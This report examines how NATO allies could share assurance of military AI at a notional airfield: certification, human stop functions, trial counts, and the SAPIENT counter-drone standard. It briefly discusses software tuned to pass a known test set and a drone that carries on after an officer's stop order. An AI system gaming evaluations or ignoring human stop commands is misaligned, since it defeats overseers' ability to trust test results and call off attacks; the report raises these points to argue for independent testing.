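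STANAG 4671 covers the airworthiness of fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. If one country's authority certifies that an aircraft complies, other countries that have ratified the agreement are supposed to approve it for their airspace more quickly. The agreement does not cover whether the aircraft attacks the right targets. Its 2009 edition excluded weapons release, crew training and the security of the control link against interference. It also excluded flight that the crew cannot predict, which is the first problem that AI raises.

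Recognising another country's certificate also depends on seeing the evidence behind it. In 2013 Germany cancelled the Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone based on the American Global Hawk, after spending more than 500 million euros on it. The defence ministry estimated that certification for European airspace would cost up to 600 million euros more, partly because it lacked American technical documents. The manufacturer disputed the estimate. The US Air Force's years of flying the Global Hawk could not replace the documents.

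Two newer programmes would extend recognition to ammunition. NATO's Ammunition Recognition Programme is meant to let allies rely on each other's certificates. In February 2025 NATO invited its members to endorse the programme, share their test data and write NATO's munitions standards into contracts with industry. The European Union put 50 million euros into a similar effort, starting with 155 mm ammunition, so that members need not repeat each other's tests (European Defence Agency's *EDA to coordinate ammunition qualification tests* (2026)). The agency describes it as a first step. Because it is an EU programme, it would not by itself determine which ammunition the United States, Britain or Turkey accept.

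| Arrangement | What allies accept from each other | What each nation still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4107, quality assurance | Another government's inspection of a supplier | Decides whether the product is suitable |
| STANAG 4671, airworthiness | A finding that the aircraft is safe to fly | Approves its use, weapons and crews |
| Small-arms design number | Test results and a declaration of interchangeability | Decides whether to buy and issue the ammunition |
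| AOP-29, artillery record | Nothing automatically | Often repeats the tests |
| NATO and EU recognition programmes | Certificates or test results, if the programmes succeed | For now, much of its own testing |

Governments seem more willing to accept a partner's facts than its decision that something is good enough. Ally A might accept Ally C's measurements of how often the radar mislabels helicopters, if it could see how Ally C made them. It would be less likely to accept Ally C's conclusion that the radar is safe to use with an armed drone, because Ally A would have to answer for the strike.

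### How many allies do what they ratified

Nobody appears to have published a full audit of which NATO standards the allies have implemented. The closest substitute is a briefing in which NATO (2020) counted the implementation reports for 11 doctrine publications. Between 5 and 14 of the about 30 allies had reported implementing each publication. The average was fewer than ten, or about a third of the alliance.

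Some of the shortfall is because allies have had less time to report on newer publications. The three oldest publications, from 2008 to 2015, averaged about 13 reports each, while the three from 2017 and 2018 averaged 7. But the oldest had been in force for over a decade and had still drawn reports from fewer than half the allies. A missing report also doesn't prove that an ally ignored the doctrine, since its staff may have changed the manuals and never filed the form. Because the figures measure reporting, an assessor can't always tell from them which allies have implemented a standard.

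Most allies had not reported implementing NATO doctrine, which casts some doubt on a common view of the alliance's standards. An official told AFP that standards on procedures, which include doctrine, are easy to implement and that equipment is the "larger issue". Poor attendance at meetings may partly explain the low reported implementation. In 2018, between 4 and 11 allies missed more than half the meetings of each of the six boards that oversee operational standards.

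The most quoted figure for artillery, 14 allies, has been used to count two different things. In 2024, Reuters reported that 14 allies had reserved the right to deviate from the 155 mm standard, which would be 44% of the alliance. A year earlier, Ostiller's article gave the same number for allies that make their own version of the shell. A country could do either without the other, so the figure is good evidence of fragmentation but does not reliably show what any particular ally has promised.

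NATO does collect other information. Its operational headquarters writes a yearly report that identifies shortfalls in standardisation but doesn't prescribe remedies, according to Deni and colleagues. Its database of lessons learned has several hundred entries tagged for interoperability, but NATO has no structured way to extract and use them.

Some countries check standards more carefully before agreeing to them. *Monitoring STANAG Implementation* (Myriounis, 2018) describes how Greece first asks whether a standard concerns a capability it has. If so, its experts work out the effect on training, equipment, budgets and law before the government replies to NATO. Greece also tries to write standards into its defence planning, which gives them a better chance of getting a budget and a deadline. The presentation gives the example of Mode 5, a newer form of the identification equipment that failed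 on the British Tornado in 2003. Mode 5 became a major capability requirement in 2017.

### Adopting civilian standards

NATO would like to write fewer standards of its own, and its directive already instructs working groups to look for outside ones first. The groups can adopt a civilian standard, refer to it in a NATO document or reproduce parts of it, as long as they respect the copyright. Luzeaux, the digital transformation champion, told the conference that NATO had long been known for "too many" standards that took too long to implement (Defense One).

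His rule to adopt and "not adapt" goes further than the directive. Once NATO changes a civilian standard, products built for the civilian market no longer comply automatically, and NATO has to revise its own version whenever the civilian one changes. The American extensions to the command-message standard caused similar problems.

Speed is another reason. NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* calls for allies to adopt new technology within 24 months in most cases. But NATO reviews its standards every five years by default, up from every three, according to the NATO Standardization Office. An ally could introduce two generations of a drone between reviews. Using a standard that a civilian body revises more often would help, but only if NATO's covering agreement lets allies move to the new edition without ratifying again.

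Adopting civilian standards works best where soldiers and civilians need the same thing, such as a file format, a radio protocol or an orderly way of recording software changes. It works less well for hazards that civilian engineers seldom face. ISO/IEC 42001, a civilian standard for how organisations manage AI, can help a buyer judge whether a company controls its development process, but it includes no test of how a radar performs when an enemy tries to fool it.

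NATO's quality publications suggest a way around this. They leave ISO 9001, the civilian standard for quality management, unchanged and add military requirements to it. A company can keep its ISO 9001 certificate and show separately that it meets the military requirements. Allies could do the same for AI by leaving the civilian standard unchanged and covering jamming, deception and the use of force in a separate document. NATO already recommends an outside standard, SAPIENT, for counter-drone sensors.

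### Conditions for success

The ammunition cases suggest six conditions under which allies will use each other's equipment without starting again. The last column shows what each condition would require for Ally C's radar.

| Condition | Small arms | 155 mm artillery | Ally C's radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass mark for everyone | The manual fixes it | Common test methods, but national pass marks | A maximum share of helicopters labelled hostile in agreed tests |
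| An outside check on the tester | Regional centres and certified facilities | None by NATO | A test team that Ally A and Ally B can inspect |
| A result tied to the exact item | Design number | Reports on particular combinations | A number for each software version and its settings |
| Checks after approval | Yearly production sample | National tests of batches | A new test when the software changes |
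| A buyer or commander who refuses the rest | NATO's joint purchases | Varies by country | No connection to the airfield's network without a pass |
| National rules that accept the result | Largely | Often not | Written acceptance before deployment |

The comparison doesn't prove that these conditions caused the success. Rifle cartridges are also cheap and simple, and they come in one piece. If simplicity was the main cause, copying the test centres would help little with artillery or AI. The EU's programme should provide some evidence, since it tries to introduce common procedures for a complicated round. If its members stop retesting each other's shells, the institutions matter more than the simplicity. If they keep retesting, the artillery problem probably has causes that common procedures don't address.

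Some of the conditions also matter more than others. STANAG 4586 already standardises the messages between drones and control stations, as the fuze agreement standardised its signals, but complying with either leaves important questions open. A pass mark for behaviour would answer some of them, but without a buyer who insists on it, it could end up like the tank-gun agreements.

### How far software resembles ammunition

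Software is easier to control than ammunition in one way, because copies of a program are identical and a digital fingerprint calculated from the file can confirm this within seconds. Cartridges from the same production line differ slightly, which is why NATO wants a sample every year. Ally A could use the fingerprint to check that the radar at the airfield runs exactly the version the testers approved. It would also have to check the settings, since a changed threshold can alter the radar's behaviour without altering the program.

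Testing a program also costs less than testing shells, which can each be fired only once. Testers can run a program on the same recorded radar returns thousands of times, at night and without a range. They could also replace one part and keep everything else the same, which is hard to do outdoors.

If the manufacturer updates the radar every month, a yearly sample would examine one version in twelve, and 60 versions could be released between two reviews of the standard. Each version would therefore need its own design number. This is possible for most military AI, because engineers train the model and then freeze it before release. A system that kept learning during an operation would differ within days from the version that passed. Allies could reasonably require such a system to stop learning before it connects to anyone else's weapons.

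Software can also be trained to pass a particular test. A cartridge performs no better when its manufacturer knows the test in advance, so NATO can safely publish its manual. But if the makers of Ally C's radar know which 200 recorded flights the testers will use, they can tune the software to those flights, perhaps without meaning to cheat, and the score will be little guide to how it performs on others. The testers need recordings that the manufacturer has never seen, and must replace them regularly. A nation that tests its own product and reports the result, as in artillery, will find it hard to show its partners that it has done this, so the case for an independent test centre is stronger for AI than it was for rifle ammunition.

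An enemy also adapts, unlike the heat and damp that affect a cartridge. An opponent who learns that the radar overlooks drones flying close to the helicopter's route will send the next ones that way, so a test result from the spring may be worthless by the autumn even if nobody has changed the software. The testers would have to add new enemy tactics as they appear, much as Ukrainian gunners added new combinations to their table.

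A pass alone would not be enough either. A soldier needs only the symbol on the crate, but Ally B's software needs the radar's error rates to work out what "90% hostile" means at this airfield. An enemy could also use those rates to work out how to get past the radar. Allies already hesitate to share data on how lethal their shells are, and they are likely to be more guarded about error rates. The test centre could give the rates to the nations that connect to the radar and publish only the fact that it passed.

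A full NATO agreement is still the right place for rules that every ally must follow identically, such as the format of a log or the meaning of a stop order. It is a poor place to start setting standards for how AI systems behave, because 32 countries would have to agree on a pass mark that none of them has tried. The three allies at the airfield could instead sign an agreement among themselves, as the five ballistics partners did. They could add a shared test team and a commander who keeps untested versions off the network, both of which those partners lacked. Once the agreement had worked for a year or two, they could offer it to the rest of NATO. They should publish their test method from the start and keep only the recordings secret, so that they don't end up with a test that competes with another group's.

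## Writing an assurance requirement for AI that allies can share

Before the three allies at the airfield can sign such an agreement, they need a text that states what evidence each system must have. NATO has worked on common rules for AI since 2021. Before then, CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned that if each country wrote its own ethical rules for military AI, one ally might field a system that another could not use.

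### From principles to a certification standard

In October 2021 NATO adopted its first AI strategy, in which the allies committed themselves to six principles of responsible use:

- **Lawfulness:** allies develop and use AI in line with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** people remain clearly responsible for what the AI does.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand and review the AI to an appropriate degree.
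- **Reliability:** each application has well-defined uses, and allies test it within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governability:** people can interact with the AI appropriately, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.
- **Bias mitigation:** allies take steps to minimise unintended bias in the software and its data.

The principles are a political commitment, not a STANAG, so allies have neither ratified them nor stated reservations. They do not override national obligations. Certification can follow NATO procedures, national procedures or both.

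In October 2022, NATO's defence ministers endorsed an autonomy plan. Under the plan, NATO applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI and wants allies to be able to deploy interoperable "systems of systems" together. The ministers also set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each ally nominates one expert. NATO announced that the board's first task would be to write a certification standard for responsible AI.

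NATO planned this as a process standard, which covers how an organisation develops and manages its AI rather than how well a particular radar performs. Once it was issued, NATO's own bodies would have to comply, but allies could choose whether to use it.

The board started work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO (2023). In November 2024, the British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) still described the standard as under development. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but not its completion.

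NATO does not appear to have published a finished standard by December 2026. It may have issued the standard internally or put the work into other guidance, so the effort has not necessarily failed. But an assessor at the airfield cannot count on a supplier having a NATO certificate.

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 promised more standards and assessment templates, a network of AI test sites across the alliance, and a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certification. It gave no new date for the standard from NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. In November 2026 NATO described the board as the focal point of its work on governing responsible AI. Neither that description nor the summary of the board's founding terms gives it the power to approve or reject an ally's system.

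Two newer activities may affect the airfield sooner. NATO's range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first testing campaign in March 2026, and the counter-drone plan from the Ankara summit includes a marketplace for "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible" systems. If buyers come to rely on that label, it will work as a certificate even if NATO doesn't call it one. Ally B would then need to know what the test covered, because a drone could pass a test of its flight and radio even if no one had tried to call off an attack.

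Agreement on the principles has weakened. ICDS argues that the United States has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. Kliman (2026), in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, finds that the United States and its allies have no foundational standard for military AI, and that the United States has moved away from a 2024 blueprint for responsible use that 60 countries endorsed. The allies' engineering rules for testing AI have more in common than their principles do.

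### What evidence governments already ask for

Britain's directive separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. They must define the environment in which the AI performs acceptably, test the AI throughout that environment, including at its edges, and show that it behaves safely outside it. Every model for real-world use must come with the information people need to judge its risks, which should include its known errors and weaknesses. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new. Users must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds. The directive also bases British policy on "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in the ministry's wording on human involvement.

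The ministry called the directive an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A year later, MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the work as "at a formative stage". By then, seventeen defence organisations had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. In 2026 the ministry's AI centre added a handbook on how it expects developers to produce evidence, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

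If British forces want to use foreign AI, one of those senior officers must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The requirement is weaker when Britain shares its own AI. The officer "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. An ally offering AI to Britain can therefore expect more questions than one receiving it.

The American rules are spread over more documents. A DoD manual (2024) covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, and a separate DoD guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems.

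*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the core testing rules for buying software omit some of what a team needs to plan tests of AI. The rest is in supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). An ally should therefore ask which documents an American programme followed. CDAO also offers a toolkit that teams can use to evaluate their own projects. Self-evaluation can help a team find problems early, but an ally shouldn't treat the result as independent evidence.

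The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a white paper, so it doesn't bind governments, though EU defence ministries approved it in December 2024. An annex defines properties of trustworthy AI and suggests ways to measure them, such as introducing errors and simulating attacks. In one of the paper's use cases, operators need a clear view of the system's status to understand their decisions.

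| Evidence | Britain | United States | European Defence Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Tests across the defined environment and at its edges | A description of the conditions in the test plan | Scenarios for particular uses |
| Performance | Targets, with confidence matched to the risk | Measures specific to AI | Measures for listed properties |
| What the operator sees | A design that helps users understand the system | Clear feedback on the system's status | A clear view of the system's status |
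| Interference | Analysis of attempts to mislead the AI | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Simulated attacks |
| Changes | Tests of old and new behaviour | New tests of critical safety features | Attention to keeping the AI effective and up to date |

The American entries on the operator, interference and changes come from the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, so they may not match the revision President Trump ordered.

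The three sets of rules require some of the same kinds of evidence, but they don't set a common pass mark. Britain's directive expressly provides no scale of dependability. The people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is good enough for the way they rely on the system. Two allies could therefore read the same test report and reach opposite decisions.

The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military aviation, says it is "not currently possible to be prescriptive" about how to resolve the differences between assuring AI and assuring ordinary software without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to limit the harm. A shared requirement would therefore do better to test what a drone does than to dictate how its AI works. It could also require a simple guard outside the AI, such as conventional software that blocks any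 attack more than 5 kilometres from the airfield.

### Turning governability into a requirement

NATO's governability principle calls for steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when systems "demonstrate unintended behaviour". Suppose a fourth country, Ally D, brings its own interceptor drone to the airfield. Ally D's engineers take "unintended behaviour" to mean a malfunction, so they built a monitor that lands the drone if it strays from its planned course. The drone accepts no orders after launch. Ally A takes the phrase to cover any result its officer doesn't want, and gives the officer a stop command. Both allies can say they comply with the principle.

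Now Ally C's radar labels the medical helicopter hostile, and both drones fly towards it. The officer notices the mistake and sends a stop order. Ally A's drone turns away, but Ally D's carries on because it is on course for its assigned target and its monitor detects no fault. The principle sets no time limit either, so a drone that takes 30 seconds to respond could also satisfy it.

A requirement has to settle these questions. This one is for interceptor drones at the airfield, and its numbers are invented.

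| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim | If a stop order from an authorised person reaches the drone at least 5 seconds before impact, the drone breaks off the attack |
| Conditions of use | Attacks on uncrewed aircraft within 5 km of the airfield, by day or night, with up to one in ten signals lost, before and after a handover |
| Test | Testers send stop orders during practice attacks, half of them between 5 and 6 seconds before impact, and include attacks in which the drone is working perfectly |
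| Pass mark | The drone passes at least 100 metres from the target, makes its weapon safe and reports this within 2 seconds; testers show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time |
| Evidence | Times and positions for every trial, the software version and settings, and the reason for excluding any trial |
| Acceptance | A named official from each nation accepts the result for that nation's forces, and the airfield commander decides whether to connect the drone |

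Ally D's drone would fail at once. It could still be useful in an area with no other aircraft, but Ally D would have to seek approval for that use under different conditions.

A pass mark also has to be physically possible. To move 100 metres sideways in 5 seconds, a drone must accelerate at 2 × 100 ÷ 5² = 8 metres per second squared, slightly less than the acceleration of gravity. A small interceptor could plausibly do this. If the allies required 400 metres in the same time, the drone would need more than three times the acceleration of gravity, and the requirement might exclude every drone they own.

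The table covers only one part of governability. The allies would need further claims about what the drone does when its link fails and how an officer learns that something is going wrong. The stop function is a good place to start because its result is easy to observe.

### How many trials are enough

A success rate means little unless the testers also say how many trials they ran. For example, a drone with a 10% chance of ignoring each stop order would still obey 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

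To show with 95% confidence that a drone succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers need enough trials that a drone at exactly 99% would get through them all without a failure no more than 5% of the time:

*0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 299*

| Success rate to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
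| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Before they start, the testers must decide how many failures they will allow. Otherwise they could add trials after each failure until the drone passes.

The figures also depend on the trials being independent and representative of the conditions of use. If testers fly all 299 on calm days with a perfect radio link, they learn very little about performance in wind and jamming. They could fly some of the trials and simulate the rest, but only after checking that the simulation reproduces the real flights. The British directive requires teams to analyse the differences between the test environment and the real one.

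Allies should consider how often they will need the stop when they choose its success rate. If officers call off one attack in 20 and the stop fails once in 100 attempts, an unwanted attack continues about once in 2,000 attacks (1/20 × 1/100). The allies may accept that for attacks on drones over open fields. If a helicopter lands every hour, they may want the 99.9% row, or they could close the area to drones while the helicopter is flying.

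### A draft for the airfield

A full requirement for the airfield must cover all three systems and more than the stop function. The draft below separates the wording all three allies can share from what each must declare for itself.

| Clause | Common text | Each nation declares | Each nation may keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | "The systems defend this airfield against small uncrewed aircraft. Any other use needs a new approval." | Its system's part in the task | What else the system does at home |
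| 2. Operating limits | "Each system warns the officer when it is outside its limits." | Area, weather, and types and speeds of target | How far beyond the limits the system still works |
| 3. Known errors | "Each nation reports the errors found in the agreed test, including how often its system takes a helicopter for a drone." | Error rates and the number of trials | The technical causes |
| 4. Human control settings | "Nobody changes a setting that affects attacks without the airfield commander's consent." | Its human control declaration, and who can change each setting | How to unlock the settings |
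| 5. Stop function | "A drone breaks off if a stop order reaches it at least 5 seconds before impact." | Who may send a stop, and the test results | The codes that prove an order is genuine |
| 6. Logs | "Each system records the tracks, the orders, the software version and what the officer saw, with synchronised clocks. Its owner keeps the record for one year." | Who holds the record, and how partners obtain it | Raw sensor data, except in an investigation |
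| 7. Change notices | "No nation connects a changed system until its partners have received a notice and accepted the change." | What changed, and what behaviour it could affect | The code, and the details of any security hole |

Clause 5 needs an equivalent for Ally C's radar, because a wrong track can start an attack. Ally C should be able to withdraw a track. Ally B's software should immediately show the officer that the track was withdrawn, not just delete the symbol, because an officer who sees a target vanish may think the radar has lost it.

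Clause 3 requires the number of trials because a short test can produce a low error rate by chance. Suppose Ally C's radar labels a helicopter hostile in 2 of 300 passes. The observed error rate is 0.7%, but the true rate could easily be 2%. Ally B should use the higher figure when deciding how much to trust the label.

Secrecy is easiest to handle in clause 2. If Ally C's radar can detect small drones at 18 kilometres, Ally C can declare 15. Its partners then plan for less warning than they will get, which is the safer mistake, and an enemy who steals the document doesn't learn the radar's full range.

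Known errors are harder to keep secret. Suppose the radar often loses drones that fly low along a nearby river. Ally C would like to hide this from an enemy, but if it also hides it from Ally A, the commander may leave the river unguarded. Ally C can keep the technical cause secret, but it has to tell its partners about any failure that would change what they do, even if only three named officers are allowed to know.

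A British force would probably ask for this anyway. Its directive requires that the person who owns the risk have enough information to understand it before anyone reuses an existing model. That information should include the model's known errors and weaknesses. Under the directive, when security prevents full openness, staff should find another way to understand the system well enough. For example, Ally B's engineers might test the radar themselves without seeing its code.

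The allies should also agree on what happens when an entry is left empty. If Ally C won't give an error rate for helicopters, Ally B's software could treat the radar's "hostile" label as "unknown" until a camera confirms it. Ally C could then keep the error rate secret, but the airfield's defence would rely less on its radar.

### One certificate or one requirement for each use

A general certificate like the one NATO's board set out to write would save work. A company could show once that it controls its data, records its changes and trains its staff, and every ally could rely on that. Small companies would benefit most, since they can't answer 32 different questionnaires.

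Ally A can't learn from such a certificate whether the radar confuses helicopters with drones. Good engineers produce fewer bad systems, but a radar they build for the open sea can still work poorly near a town. Britain's directive doesn't list compliant systems, partly because compliance depends on how teams develop and use a system. NATO's reliability principle ties testing to defined uses, which supports separate requirements.

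If the allies wrote a separate requirement for every radar, drone and task, they would have too many documents and repeat the problem of the 60,000 artillery combinations. They can avoid much of this by reusing clauses. The rules on logs and change notices could be identical for a supply program and an armed drone, and a general certificate could show that the supplier is able to follow them. For each kind of use, the allies would then write only new limits, error rates and pass marks.

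Kliman suggests starting with less disputed uses, such as logistics, cyber defence and the processing of surveillance data. These suit a first agreement because governments that disagree about AI in targeting may still agree on how to test a program that predicts when trucks need repairs.

Surveillance data is a riskier choice than it looks, because Ally C's radar processes it and the radar's output can send a drone towards a helicopter. The allies should therefore classify each use of AI by how its output is used. A program that counts trucks for a weekly report could have a short requirement. If the same program sends the trucks' positions to a gun, it should meet the requirement for targeting.

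### Slower adoption and lower standards

Commanders may object that common rules will delay equipment they need now. NATO has tried to prevent this since it founded the review board, whose terms forbid "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. The MOD reports that clear rules have helped it adopt AI faster, because teams and companies know what they have to show. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) likewise attributes slow adoption in the US military partly to uncertainty about testing and assurance. Neither source is neutral, since the ministry is judging its own policy and the American paper promotes an assurance process, but the argument is plausible because companies can't plan their tests without knowing what standard they have to meet.

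Running 299 trials takes longer than running 59, but the allies could reduce the delay by approving the drone in stages. After 59 trials without a failure, which show a success rate of at least 95%, the commander could use the drone in a sector closed to crewed aircraft. After 299, the commander could open the sector to the helicopter. The airfield would get some protection within weeks, while trials continued for the riskier use.

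The other objection is that 32 governments will agree only on a pass mark that the weakest system can meet. This is likely if the requirement sets a single mark for every purpose. The allies could instead agree on one test and a minimum mark for connecting to the network, and let each government set a higher mark for its own forces.

Suppose the minimum for the stop function is 95% and Ally A wants 99%. Ally A doesn't have to repeat the first 59 trials if its inspectors can check how the testers ran them. It can pay for another 240, for a total of 299. Governments often repeated each other's artillery tests, but here their trials would add to a shared set of results.

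A minimum can do harm if people treat it as proof of safety. A minister might ask why Ally A refuses a drone that "meets the NATO standard". The certificate should therefore state the result and the approved use as well as the word "pass", for example "59 stops out of 59, in airspace closed to crewed aircraft". Ally A could then cite the helicopter as its reason for refusing.

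## Testing combinations and renewing approval after updates

A result of 59 stops out of 59 applies to the drone as the testers flew it, with one radar, one command-and-control system and one version of each program. When an ally replaces the radar or installs an update, somebody has to decide how much of that evidence still applies. NATO has gained experience with such combinations through exercises that connect dozens of products using SAPIENT, a message standard for counter-drone equipment.

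### SAPIENT's route from Britain to NATO

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the innovation agency Innovate UK developed SAPIENT ("Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology") to connect sensors from different manufacturers. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) dates the project to 2013. Dstl's *Plug and play autonomous sensors* describes an early demonstration in which a camera followed people by itself while other software combined the sensors' reports and gave the sensors new tasks, "all without human control". That was a selling point for a surveillance system. In December 2021 the designers extended the standard to effectors, meaning equipment that acts against a drone, such as jammers and interceptors. An assessor would want to know at what point a human controls the use of these effectors.

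NATO tested SAPIENT in November 2021 at its counter-drone Technical Interoperability Exercise (TIE). The British government's news story *NATO trials Dstl standard for counter-drone systems* reports more than 70 connections between counter-drone and command-and-control systems. Seventeen sensor modules connected to seven decision-making modules, in some cases with no integration work. Experience at the exercises also led the designers to replace a text format with a binary one, which made messages about 60% smaller. The British Standards Institution published the specification in May 2023, and it is free to download.

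By the September 2023 exercise, SAPIENT was feeding sensor data into 12 command-and-control applications. NATO planned to make it a standardization agreement (STANAG). Savage reported in *NATO to adopt SAPIENT as C-UAS standard* that ratification would begin in 2024, take a year and require approval from 14 countries.

SAPIENT had instead become a recommendation, STANREC 4869, by October 2025, when NCIA's *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2025) cited it in a call for counter-drone suppliers. It is unclear why the plan changed, though a STANREC may have been quicker because it only requires that no one object. The choice seems inconsistent with NATO's own directive, which reserves STANRECs for matters unrelated to interoperability. It also means that no ally has promised to implement SAPIENT.

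Buyers can supply some of the missing pressure. In March 2026 the United States and Britain signed a declaration of intent to establish common data standards for counter-drone systems. *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* (Scher, 2026) reports that the American task force that runs a marketplace for such systems will make compliance an entry requirement. The announcement doesn't name SAPIENT, so it isn't evidence that the United States has adopted the British standard. *U.S. Army signs counter-UAS letter of intent with NATO allies* (Chomsky) reports that the US Army signed a letter of intent in June to give allies access to its marketplace.

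### What the messages carry

In a SAPIENT network, each sensor processes its own data and sends the results instead of the raw readings. Fusion software merges the results into tracks and sends tasks back to the sensors and effectors. Marshall and colleagues define five key messages.

| Message | What it carries | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | What the equipment can detect, its expected errors and the tasks it accepts | How the manufacturer measured the errors |
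| Status report | Whether the equipment is working, where it is and what it can see | How well it is working, unless the manufacturer chooses to report it |
| Detection report | An object's number and position, often with a type and a confidence level | What test an object must meet to get a label |
| Alert | A warning, or a request for permission | Whether a person or a program answers |
| Task | An order to look, track or change mode, which the equipment accepts or rejects | How the equipment carries out the order |

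The standard specifies what the components exchange and leaves their inner workings to the manufacturers, according to the British guidance page *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*. This protects companies' algorithms and makes joining easier.

Under the 2023 document, fusion software that merges detections can list the individual detections behind the result. At the airfield, Ally B could use that list as the source record that keeps it from counting one sighting twice. But the list is optional, so two systems can connect without it.

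The network closes a connection only after 60 seconds without a message. During that time, a failed radar looks the same as one that has detected nothing, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 3 kilometres. The document allows status reports as often as once a second, so Ally C could send them at that rate and Ally B could warn its officer after three missing reports.

Stopping a task returns the equipment to its previous task. This is convenient for a camera, but an officer who stops an interceptor drone's attack on a helicopter could send the drone back to an earlier attack order. A later edition of the standard may handle this differently, so the allies should test the stop command before relying on it.

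The fusion software in a SAPIENT network generates most tasks by itself, but its designers let an operator override it, for instance where an effector needs a person in the loop. The network can therefore transmit an officer's decision but does not need one to run.

### What a connection certificate shows

NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026) reports that TIE26, held in the Netherlands in May 2026, involved 40 companies, more than 60 commercial systems and 40 command-and-control applications. That makes more than 2,400 possible pairs of systems and applications. Airwayz (2026), one of the companies, announced that NATO's agency had certified its command-and-control system to connect with 31 fusion nodes and 15 edge nodes (sensors and effectors). It added that "only a handful" of the command-and-control systems had sent tasks directly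 to effectors. Companies therefore have much more practice so far in sharing sensor data than in commanding one another's weapons.

Such a certificate shows that particular products exchanged messages under STANREC 4869, which could save engineers days of work at the airfield. Dstl also offers a free tool that tests whether a component's messages comply with the standard. Neither the certificate nor the tool shows how often a sensor mistakes a helicopter for a drone, whether an officer has time to look at the target, or whether a stop order takes effect before impact.

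NCIA assessed more than connections at TIE26. Its main criteria included track stability, identification quality and how well the whole chain worked against representative drones. The published criteria did not include human control. After the exercise, an executive at Airwayz said that drone attacks can exceed what "any human-led C2 can process alone". Airwayz sells automation, but if the executive is right, the officer's workload is the most important thing to measure.

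A certificate should also name the software versions. The version number in SAPIENT's files identifies the edition of the standard. The 2023 document describes this number as informational only, and products don't use it to agree on a common edition. *SAPIENT Proto Files* says the specification is likely to change, so last year's certificate may not apply to this year's products even if their AI is unchanged.

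NATO took the best performers from TIE26 to Latvia in August for Baltic Trust, an exercise in which soldiers used the equipment in the field. Captain Joe Pisoni, who directs the wider series, said that technical interoperability "is only the starting point" (NCIA, 2026). *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that NATO's FUSE event in October linked sensors, networks, targeting software and counter-drone weapons in a single chain, and used AI to connect different command-and-control systems. The AI that connects two systems is another component for the allies to test, and it will have its own updates.

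### Testing a whole mission task

NATO has an older method for testing multiple connections at once. Under Federated Mission Networking, members and partners build compatible networks before a mission and connect them when it starts. The idea came from Afghanistan, where the allies began linking national networks in 2010 because those networks had been unable to share information. Participants agree on new specifications every few years, and each builds its own part to match.

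To validate the result, testers follow a "mission thread", a complete task such as evacuating a casualty, through all the people and systems involved. They check, for example, whether the helicopter crew receives the position that a medic from another country entered, and how long it takes to arrive. Testing each connection separately can miss errors that build up along the way. One system might round the position, the next might convert it to a different map grid, and a third might drop a note about power lines because it has no field for notes.

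Many of these systems are tested together before a mission at CWIX, a yearly exercise in Poland. Testers record whether each exchange succeeded, partly succeeded or revealed a problem, and engineers fix what they can during the exercise. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Transformation Champions Align Efforts to Accelerate Digital Transformation* (2026) describes the purpose of the exercise but not how many tests failed. An overall success rate would not help an assessor at the airfield much anyway. The assessor should ask for the entries on the systems in question, then check that any fix made in Poland reached the version now in service, because a company may never add its engineers' fixes from the exercise to the product.

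Two mission threads cross at the airfield. In one, the radar detects a drone, Ally B's software ranks it, an officer approves an attack and Ally A's drone carries it out. In the other, a hospital asks for a helicopter, air traffic control approves its route and somebody enters the route in Ally B's system. Each thread could pass its own test. The allies should run both at the same time and delay the helicopter's flight plan by two minutes, to see whether the officer still finds out who is flying there.

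### What naval and AUKUS trials add

Even large exercises cannot test every combination of systems. REPMUS 2026 in Portugal lasted 26 days and involved 3,700 participants, according to NATO. Its 300 uncrewed systems could form 44,850 pairs, so testing them all during the exercise would have meant testing 1,725 pairs a day. Organisers have to choose, so a partner should ask which pairs they tested.

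In April 2023, drones and ground vehicles from Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security partnership, jointly searched for military vehicles at Upavon in southern England. The British government reported that the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained models while the drones were in flight. In a later trial in Australia, the partners tested robotic vehicles under electronic attack and interference with satellite navigation.

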